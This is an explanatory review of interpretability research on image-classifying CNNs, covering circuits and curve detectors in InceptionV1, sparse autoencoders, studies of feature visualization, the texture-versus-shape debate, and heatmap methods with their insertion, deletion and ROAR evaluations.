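 2 -1 -1 -1  2
 0  0  0  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0
```

If the earlier detector responds at 1 at each of the five positions on the arch, the sum is 10. If a straight horizontal edge makes it respond at 0.5 all along the second row, the sum is only 2. The later detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The grids from earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arch, so a curve facing the opposite way reduces the sum. The pattern of weights also rotates with the preferred orientation, so an account of one detector largely explains the other nine.

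The real grids are less tidy. Olah and colleagues obtained them by multiplying two successive steps of the network together, ignoring a point in between where the network replaces negative values with 0. There are also many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't understand.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a longer circuit for dog heads, which spans four layers. The network has separate filters for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. Later filters combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The separate treatment of the two directions was a surprise, because a network could have detected dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The circuit is only part of the mechanism, since parts of the head also influence the later filters by more direct routes.

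### Setting the weights by hand

The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve detectors from the explanation. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides by Olah (2020), describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of filters over five layers, without training them or copying the learned weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested the hand-set and learned detectors on drawn curves. The two sets responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations. The main difference was that the hand-set detectors were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

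This is good evidence that the explanation is detailed enough to produce a working curve detector, since a vague or mistaken one would probably have failed. But the researchers compared responses, not weights, and different computations can produce matching outputs, as they did in networks A and B. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way has to come from its learned weights. Responses to clean drawings also don't establish what causes the many weak responses to ordinary photographs.

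Another test is to change the learned network. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. In an example from Olah's slides, removing the dog circuit's detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

Suppose someone halves the pillow weight in network A, from 2 to 1. For an ordinary photograph with a bed and a pillow, the sum falls from 1 to 0, and the label changes to "kitchen". If the pillow response is 1.5, the sum is 0.5 and the label is still "bedroom". Anyone with the weights can predict both results. The bedroom rule, extracted by thresholding filters, doesn't predict them because it doesn't mention the weight and gives the same answer in both cases.

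However, a circuit usually explains much less of the network's behaviour. The curve circuit, which ARC also uses as an example, explains responses in an early layer but doesn't explain any label. Even an accurate explanation of how the network detects curves would be almost useless to the clerk who checks bedroom labels. Olah and colleagues hope that claims about a whole model can eventually be broken down into claims about circuits.

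### Curve detectors spread over several filters

A circuit is hard to read when its filters have several meanings. One filter in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two filters with five meanings each are connected, a single set of weights stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

Olah and colleagues found a case in which the network appeared to create such mixtures from a clear feature. One layer has a car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several filters that mainly detect dogs. This is the superposition that Sawant and Krejčí described. It lets the network represent cars without using a whole filter for them, and it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

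A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite the responses *x* at one position in the image as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each *dᵢ* is a direction (a fixed mixture of filters), *fᵢ(x)* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant vector. Training penalises both reconstruction error and large totals of *fᵢ(x)*, so only a few directions are active at once. This method normally uses many more directions than there are filters, unlike the factorisation in concept extraction.

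In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to five early layers, with eight times as many directions as filters in mixed3b. Some of the directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations the ten filters did not cover. The earlier account omitted these detectors because it was based on individual filters.

A double curve filter, number 359, separated mainly into three directions. Two responded to single curves and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The double curve direction became weaker and the single curve directions stronger, as expected if Gorton was right. The result also means that the features a researcher finds depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the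 work a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic test.

The autoencoders also showed that features can span several branches of a layer. Layers such as mixed3b have parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the curve detectors are concentrated in the five-by-five branch. Gorton first studied this branch alone, assuming that most features would stay within a single branch. But an autoencoder trained on all the branches together found no feature that lay entirely in the five-by-five branch, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the original circuit probably leaves out less than most circuits would, but a complete version would have to include other branches.

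### How far visualizations can mislead

Circuit researchers need to know what the filters mean before they can interpret the weights, and they often label filters based on feature visualizations. If a visualization is misleading, the mistake carries over into their interpretation of the circuit.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from these pictures. Participants saw reference images for one of InceptionV1's filters and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the filter, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. The visualizations were clearly informative, but the task was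 easy by design, because one photograph activated the filter very strongly and the other very little.

Supporters of feature visualization could reply that its main advantage is isolating causes. A photograph of a dog doesn't show whether a filter responds to the eye or to the whole face, whereas a synthetic image might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim with 323 people recruited online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a filter and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the filter's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked which copy activated the filter more. Two of the researchers also took the test, to estimate how well a person could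 do. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Reference images | Online participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

People were about seven percentage points more accurate with synthetic visualizations than with no reference images, but photographs helped just as much. Even without references, someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. So the study found no sign that visualizations help people understand causes better than photographs do.

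The test has limits. A square of fixed size can't cover an eye precisely, and people did better when the two copies differed more in their effect on the filter. The study also sampled filters from the three-by-three and pooling branches, so it did not directly test the curve detectors in the five-by-five branch. The evidence for those detectors included drawings, rotated photographs and weights as well as visualizations. The result is more worrying for the many filters that people have named after a quick look at a few pictures.

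Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can even be completely wrong. They built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has the feature visualization of a doughnut. It combines a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualization. In effect, the unit computes

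A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. When the researchers did this throughout InceptionV1's last layer, its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, falling from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This requires someone to tamper with the network, and anyone reading the weights could discover the extra classifier. Geirhos and colleagues' finding about ordinary networks is more important in practice. If a visualization for "cat" shows what the network uses in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs. They found that visualizations and photographs mostly took different paths through the network, and they conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.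 That seems too strong for filter 379, where drawings and photographs both support the visualization. But their finding is a good reason not to accept a visualization without such checks.

### How much of a network researchers have explained

Olah's slides give the team's own 2020 estimate that it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The estimate covers neurons but not the circuits that connect them. The slides also state that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. Gorton later showed that even the well-studied curve family was incomplete.

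The work is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors and spent months. They say that the basic function of a family of filters is usually clear at a glance, so a rough survey of the network would be much quicker. But such a survey would rely heavily on visualizations and example photographs, without most of the tests that make the account of the curve detectors convincing.

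Tracing circuits in one network would be more useful if other networks contained the same circuits. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they describe their evidence that circuits recur across networks as anecdotal. Finding similar filters also doesn't show that the same weights produce them.

Newer networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared how well people could interpret individual units across a range of models. Larger models, larger datasets, and different designs or training methods did not make the units easier to interpret. The study assumed that each feature belongs to a single unit, so it leaves open whether directions found by autoencoders would be easier to interpret.

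This work on InceptionV1 continued in 2025 with *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, which adds examples of features spread across different parts of the network. The paper concludes that understanding the whole network needs more work and suggests automating the interpretation of its features.

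## Claims about what a whole network relies on, such as texture

The curve circuit took months to trace and explains a handful of filters in one early layer. Other researchers have described a whole network in one sentence, such as "this network relies on texture". That sentence is a global rationale for thousands of predictions. Anyone can test it without examining the weights, by choosing images on which texture and shape would lead to different labels.

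### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images. They began with 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The elephant textures were close-ups of skin, and a bottle texture showed many bottles side by side. A style-transfer program then redrew each object with the surface of a texture. ResNet50 labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat", but it labelled the same cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant", with 64% confidence.

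The researchers made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They ignored the 80 images in which both cues came from the same category. For the rest, they calculated

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network answers with the shape category on 200 images, the texture category on 600 and some other category on 400, its shape share is 200 out of 800, or 25%, because the 400 other answers are excluded.

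Ten people who saw each image for a fraction of a second had an average shape share of 95.9%. The figure was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, has well-studied curve detectors, yet it chose the texture category more than twice as often as the shape category.

This result depends partly on how the images were made. When the researchers simply filled an object's outline with a texture, the networks still favoured texture, but less strongly.

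Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its share of shape-based decisions rose from 22% to 81%, which is good evidence that the preference for texture comes from the training images rather than the architecture.

The further conclusion that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy and robustness has weaker support. In one test, the network trained only on redrawn photographs resisted most distortions better than the ordinary network. But on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, its error score was slightly worse (77.3 against 76.7), and its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. Training on both sets of photographs lowered the corruption error score to 69.3, but the greater variety of images could explain this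 improvement as much as shape bias could.

### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how far a network could get without any large shapes. They modified ResNet50 so that it computes the evidence for each class separately in every small square patch, and then takes the average:

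score for class *c* = average over all patches *p* of evidence_c(*p*)

This model, called BagNet, averages over the patches, so their arrangement has no effect. An image of five loose wheels would therefore be stronger evidence of a bike for the model than a photograph of a complete bike.

When BagNet used patches 33 pixels wide, its top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet50 reaches about 93%. ImageNet can therefore largely be solved from small patches, but this doesn't show that ordinary CNNs solve it that way.

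Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks. The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16. They also scrambled photographs into textures that kept local features but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder.

In another test, Brendel and Bethge masked several separated patches, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the losses from masking each patch add up to the loss from masking them all, if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks did not. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a strategy similar to a BagNet's, at least in part. The evidence is strongest for VGG-16, and the scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets at all.

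A small patch can contain shapes as well as texture. BagNets, for example, recognised flamingos by their beaks.

### What a forced choice can hide

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the cue-conflict test measures which cue determines a network's prediction when two cues conflict. This can differ from how much the network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs.

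Suppose a network's score for a class is 1.0 × shape + 1.1 × texture, where each cue has a strength of 1 if it fits the class and 0 if it doesn't. The cat with an elephant's skin scores 1.0 for "cat" and 1.1 for "elephant". The texture category scores higher on every such image, so the network's shape share is 0%. Yet in an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape supplies almost half of the score for "cat", and the label stays "cat" if either cue disappears.

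The test can rank texture above shape when the network gives shape more weight. In the conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. If this doubles the texture's strength, a network that computes 1.5 × shape + 1.0 × texture will give the cat 1.5 for its shape and the elephant 2.0 for its texture.

Burgert and colleagues point out two other problems. The transferred textures carry colour and fragments of outline, so a "texture" answer may not be due to texture. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

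The formula is a problem too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape share as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The shape share also depends on the number of permitted answers. On the conflict images, the CNNs they tested identified an average of 20% of shapes and 30% of textures when limited to the test's categories, but 4% and 21% when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were available. The shape share calculated from these averages falls from 40% to 16%, though the networks are the same.

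Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes, where 1 is perfect. People may have favored shape partly because they couldn't tell what the textures were.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid disrupted local shape, the outlines of parts. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

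The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. "CLIP" refers only to the half of the model that processes images.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
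| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, though modern training can reduce this reliance considerably. They think the cue-conflict result may have reflected local shape. This is plausible, because a "texture" made of many small bottles contains plenty of local shape. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as texture and what counts as shape.

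The comparison between the table's columns is less secure than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The two percentages are on different scales, but a network could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle removes more. A stronger blur, which left about 35% of the texture, gave similar overall patterns in their tests on other datasets, so this objection doesn't refute the result.

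Shuffling also creates seams between the pieces. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the seams from a shuffled photograph over the intact original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet50's score to 0.54, while shuffling reduced it to 0.07. Both the seams and the rearrangement therefore affect the score.

Texture also mattered. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was weak and 24% when local shape was disrupted. It depended more on local shape in 88% of the classes. The exceptions with unusually low reliance on local shape included zebras, corn and stone walls, which have distinctive surfaces. The statement "shuffling hurts this ResNet50 more than smoothing does" describes these results better than the title of either side's paper.

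Suppressing one cue at a time can also mislead. In the invented network with weights of 1.0 and 1.1, removing either cue leaves the label unchanged, which would suggest that neither matters. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by suppressing two cues together on several datasets. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained.

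Kim and colleagues agree that the original test overstated the role of texture, but criticise the suppression test for not fully accounting for fine texture. Their alternative test shows the network each cue separately. Each image gets a score of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correct class's rank among all the network's outputs, so a correct class ranked fourth gives 1/4. The average score is the network's sensitivity to that cue. Texture's share of ResNet50's total sensitivity was 0.49, compared with 0.77 from the cue-conflict images.

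This near balance depends on the choice of classes. The shape images included clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images included strawberries and brain coral. Harder shapes or easier textures would change the share. The test also measures what a network can recognise from shape or texture alone, which may not be what it uses when both are present.

### Snow behind a wolf and fingers around a fish

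Claims about a particular shortcut are narrower than claims about texture and easier to check. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to separate huskies from wolves, using features from a CNN. They chose training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When the classifier labelled a husky "wolf", LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. This showed that an explanation can expose a shortcut planted on purpose, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs would confuse the two animals because of snow.

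Brendel and Bethge found a shortcut that nobody had planted. BagNet's strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs typically hold the fish up like a trophy. BagNet's score is an average over patches, so the fingers' contribution can be calculated exactly without a separate explanation method.

This evidence only suggests that ordinary CNNs recognise tench in the same way. Masking the patches that mattered most to BagNets substantially reduced other networks' confidence, but that result was an average over many classes. A direct test would remove the hands from photographs of tench and run an ordinary ResNet50 on the edited images. The Oregon State team did something similar with the printed characters on chest X-rays, so that case is more convincing.

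### Whether one sentence fits every architecture

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) compared architectures in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, using a method called cross-testing on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A program ranks the pixels of a photograph by their importance to one network's prediction, then restores them in that order to a blurred copy while a second network classifies each stage. If the second network's confidence rises quickly, the regions important to the first network's prediction are also useful to the second.

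The networks fell roughly into five families: older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, transformers, and transformers trained partly on a CNN's outputs. Regions chosen for older CNNs worked well for every family, but regions chosen for ConvNeXts worked much worse for older CNNs. Jiang and colleagues infer that older CNNs use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use. Another possible reason is that the older networks, which were trained on less varied images, perform badly on any partly blurred picture.

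The families also differed in how they combined regions. Jiang and colleagues took small sufficient sets of patches, removed more patches, and counted the reduced sets on which the network kept at least half of its original confidence. The count averaged about 300 per photograph for ResNet50 and 5,400 for ConvNeXt. Much of this difference came from normalization, the step that rescales a layer's responses. Switching a ConvNeXt with smaller filters to the normalization common in older CNNs cut the count from about 3,100 to 670. ConvNeXt is itself a convolutional network, so even the claim that CNNs need these patches together is too broad.

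Cross-testing can't settle the dispute over texture, because it compares places in the image, and shape and texture often occupy the same place. But the other experiments rule out any single description of what all CNNs rely on, or even all networks with the ResNet50 design. Training on redrawn photographs shifted one ResNet50 from relying on texture to relying on shape, and a modern training procedure more than doubled another's accuracy on shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50s on satellite and aerial photographs, where weakening texture hurt performance much more, and on medical images, where colour often mattered most.

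Jiang and colleagues also caution that the differences they found are trends across thousands of photographs, and that any of the networks may use any of the strategies on a given image.

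## Heatmaps and the tests that remove pixels

The most common explanation of a single label is a heatmap, which gives every pixel or region a number and shows the high numbers in bright colours. Different methods produce numbers that measure quite different things, but their heatmaps look much alike, so readers can easily take them all to show where the network "looked".

### Three kinds of number

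Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, calculate a weight for each filter and then add up the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here *y* is the class score, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the response of filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and Z is the number of positions. The derivative is the rate at which the score would rise if that response rose slightly. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 to keep only the regions that support the class. For the VGG network, the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 values.

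A bright region means that filters with a positive average effect on the score respond strongly there. The heatmap can omit evidence against a class. In the earlier photograph with a bed, cushions and a sink, the sink lowers network A's sum by 3, but the heatmap for "bedroom" leaves it as dark as a bare wall. Averaging can also remove a filter's contribution completely. If later layers raise the score for a bed response in the lower half of the picture and lower it equally for one in the upper half, αₖ is 0 and the bed map disappears from the heatmap, although the score depends on that map.

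Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, compares the photograph *x* with a baseline image *b*, often plain black, that stands for missing information. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *BEE*, describe it as adding up gradients along a straight path from one image to the other. For pixel *i*, the value is

mᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂vᵢ da, where v = (1 − a)b + ax

The pixel values add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. Suppose a score is bed × pillow, and both are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Along the path, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the bed and the pillow get 0.5 each. Changing only the baseline, so that its pillow value is 1, gives the bed 1 and the pillow 0, because the pillow's value no longer changes along the path. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no credit to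 black pixels, even if they make up the object.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs only the network's outputs. It hides random parts of the photograph many times and gives each pixel *p* the average score of the copies in which that pixel is visible:

importance(*p*) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(*p*) = 1 ]

M is a random mask, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, and x ⊙ M is the masked photograph. If a network outputs 1 only when a bed and a pillow are both visible, and each object is visible half the time, the bed and the pillow score 0.5. An irrelevant window scores 0.25, because the bed and the pillow are both visible in a quarter of the masks that show the window. A RISE value therefore means little except in comparison with other values in the same picture.

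### Inserting and deleting pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko also proposed the two most popular tests for comparing heatmaps. The insertion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from hottest to coldest.
2. Start from an image in which every pixel has the masking value.
3. Restore the pixels in order, a few at a time, and record the network's score for the original class after each step.
4. Plot the scores against the share of pixels restored and measure the area under the curve.

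The deletion test starts from the photograph and masks the hottest pixels first. A good heatmap should have a large area under the insertion curve, because the score rises early, and a small area under the deletion curve, because the score falls early. The following scores are invented.

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
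| Deletion | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each step adds an area equal to its width, 0.2, times the average of the scores at its two ends. The first insertion step adds 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.45)/2 = 0.05, and the other four add 0.12, 0.16, 0.175 and 0.17, so the insertion area is 0.675. The deletion steps add 0.13, 0.075, 0.035, 0.015 and 0.01, so the deletion area is 0.265.

Researchers report these areas in different ways. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.41 here. Chockler and colleagues divide each area by the network's confidence in the full photograph, which would give 0.84 for insertion and 0.33 for deletion. The insertion result can exceed 1 because part of a photograph sometimes produces higher confidence than the whole photograph.

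### Photographs with several explanations

Chockler and colleagues argue that the deletion area is not a sound measure of an explanation's quality, because deletion tests penalise a correct map of a photograph with several sufficient sets. ReX's map of one of their photographs, of a starfish, has an excellent insertion area of 0.97 but a deletion area of 0.32. The map has four separate peaks, each enough for the label "starfish". A photograph of a bison, with only one such region, has a deletion area of 0.1. In their view, a low deletion area reflects the model and the type of image, not the explanation.

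A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose a photograph is divided into five equal regions, and the score is 0.8 while at least one whole bed is visible and 0.05 otherwise. The lowest area that deleting whole regions can give is 0.125 if one region contains a bed and 0.275 if two regions each contain one, so deletion areas from different photographs are not comparable.

However, Chockler and colleagues tested all the tools on the same photographs, so the number of sufficient sets alone can't explain the differences between tools. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the average deletion area ranged from 0.10 for GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, to 0.41 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM came last of nine tools on deletion but second on insertion.

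Their further argument explains this better. Deleting pixels in an order that jumps around the picture damages all the beds at once, while an order that treats each bed as a unit removes one and leaves the next intact. The deletion test therefore gives better scores to scattered heatmaps, even if they are less informative about the separate explanations. The argument also favors ReX, which came first on insertion and sixth on deletion.

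### Images unlike any photograph

The main objection to both tests is that a half-masked image is unlike anything in the network's training data. If a grey patch covers the bed and the score falls, the network may have lost the evidence it needed, or it may respond badly to grey patches. Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim made this objection in 2019.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each partly masked image was from the nearest training image, using the network's own internal values. On average, about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from steps at which the image was far from the training data, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from steps at which it was still fairly close. This makes sense because insertion starts from a completely masked image, whereas deletion starts from the photograph and the score has usually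 collapsed before the image gets very far from the training data. Completely masked images weren't neutral, since the network still confidently predicted some class with most masking values.

They then ranked more than 15 heatmap methods on ResNet50 using 11 ways of replacing pixels, including black, noise, local averages and shuffled patches. The deletion ranking changed a great deal with the replacement, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could choose a replacement that favoured it. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't count this in its favour. They suggest that a heatmap scores best on insertion if it takes the network from unfamiliar images to familiar ones in the fewest steps, almost regardless of what the unfamiliar images contain.

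The problem occurs even in linear models. One example is a model whose score is 2 × first pixel + 1 × second pixel, with pixel values of 0.3 and 0.9. Setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the score by 0.6 and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 0.9, so the deletion test favours a heatmap that ranks the second pixel higher. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 0.3, the score falls by 0.6 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second, so the test favours the opposite ranking. Picard and colleagues show that for linear models in general, integrated gradients and RISE are among the best possible methods when the replacement is black, while methods that use only the gradient are best when it is random noise.

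Hiding information and keeping the image familiar also pull in opposite directions. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information produced stranger images.

### Retraining and other remedies

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It masks the hottest pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked images, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall is evidence in the heatmap's favour. Because the new network was trained on masked images, their unfamiliarity is no longer a plausible reason for the fall.

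The standard reply is that retraining changes the network being explained. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that network B relies on lamplight, and ROAR removes the lamplight from every photograph. The new network can learn to recognise beds instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the heatmap a poor score even though it was correct about network B. ROAR tests whether the hot pixels contain information about the class that is not available elsewhere in the image, which depends more on the photographs than on any one network. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves ROAR out of its common framework because that framework covers only tests of a fixed model.

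The shape of the masked area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap exactly covers a bird, masking leaves a bird-shaped grey patch, and a retrained network could learn to recognise the outline. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, describe a remedy called ROAD (remove and debias), a version of the deletion test that replaces each missing pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours, so the outline is harder to see. ROAD keeps the original network but takes much longer to run.

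Another remedy is to fill the removed regions with realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace the hot patches, and checks whether the label changes to the network's second choice. The method replaces 10% to 50% of the image. Beyond 50%, the generator often produced the second class by adding another object, so the label change didn't show whether the original pixels mattered.

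Picard and colleagues have a more basic objection to realistic filling. If a network labels a husky by the snow behind it, a correct heatmap marks the snow. When the test removes those pixels, the generator fills the gap with more snow, because snow fits the rest of the picture. The label stays the same, so the heatmap fails the test even though it is correct. Filling therefore works best when the network relies on the main object, which a test of explanations shouldn't assume.

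Picard and colleagues propose making a different replacement image for each network. A program adjusts an image until the values entering the network's last layer are close to zero, which makes the image effectively empty for that layer. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying familiar to the network than the standard replacements did. The idea is sensible, but it relies on feature visualization, and they acknowledge that the program may not find the best image. An image that is empty as a whole may also stop being empty when half of it is placed beside half a photograph, because the join creates new edges.

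### How far the scores agree

Some disagreement between tests is legitimate because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two measures from work on text, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall in score when only the chosen parts remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the chosen parts are removed, and a large fall is good.

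Suppose a photograph shows two beds, and a network outputs 0.8 if it can detect one complete bed and 0.05 if it can't. An explanation that picks out the first bed is perfect on sufficiency, because the score doesn't fall when only that bed is kept. It fails on comprehensiveness, because the second bed keeps the score at 0.8 when the first is removed. If an explanation picks out half of each bed instead, the score falls by 0.75 whether those halves are kept alone or removed, because neither bed is complete. This explanation therefore fails on sufficiency and does well on comprehensiveness. The measures disagree because they test different things. Insertion resembles sufficiency and deletion resembles comprehensiveness, so a similar conflict should appear in practice.

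Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. The table gives some of their results for ResNet50. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the photograph, and "blurred" means they blurred the finished heatmap before testing it.

| Heatmap | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | ROAD (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
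| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 |

Integrated gradients ranked first of the eight methods on deletion but seventh on insertion. RISE ranked first on insertion and sixth on deletion. Blurring SmoothGrad's heatmaps greatly improved their scores on insertion and ROAD and only slightly worsened them on deletion. The blur added no information about the network, so much of what these tests measure is how finely scattered a heatmap's high values are.

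They also calculated how the tests correlate across photographs, separately for each method. After they reversed the deletion scores so that higher was better on both tests, the correlation between insertion and deletion was between −0.64 and −0.72. They conclude that the two tests imply opposing definitions of a good explanation. That may be too strong, because they didn't divide the areas by the network's initial confidence. A photograph that the network classifies with high confidence will tend to have a large area under both curves, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. This alone could produce a negative correlation, whatever the quality of the heatmaps.

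Correlations across photographs can also mislead in the other direction, because two tests can agree about which photographs are easy and still disagree about which method is best. ROAD and deletion correlated at between 0.70 and 0.93, and Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest that a simpler deletion test may be an acceptable substitute when speed matters, but integrated gradients came first on deletion and seventh on ROAD. Relying on correlations across photographs may also explain why they found that the replacement value had little effect on rankings, whereas Picard and colleagues, who compared the order of the methods and tried more replacements, found a large effect on deletion.

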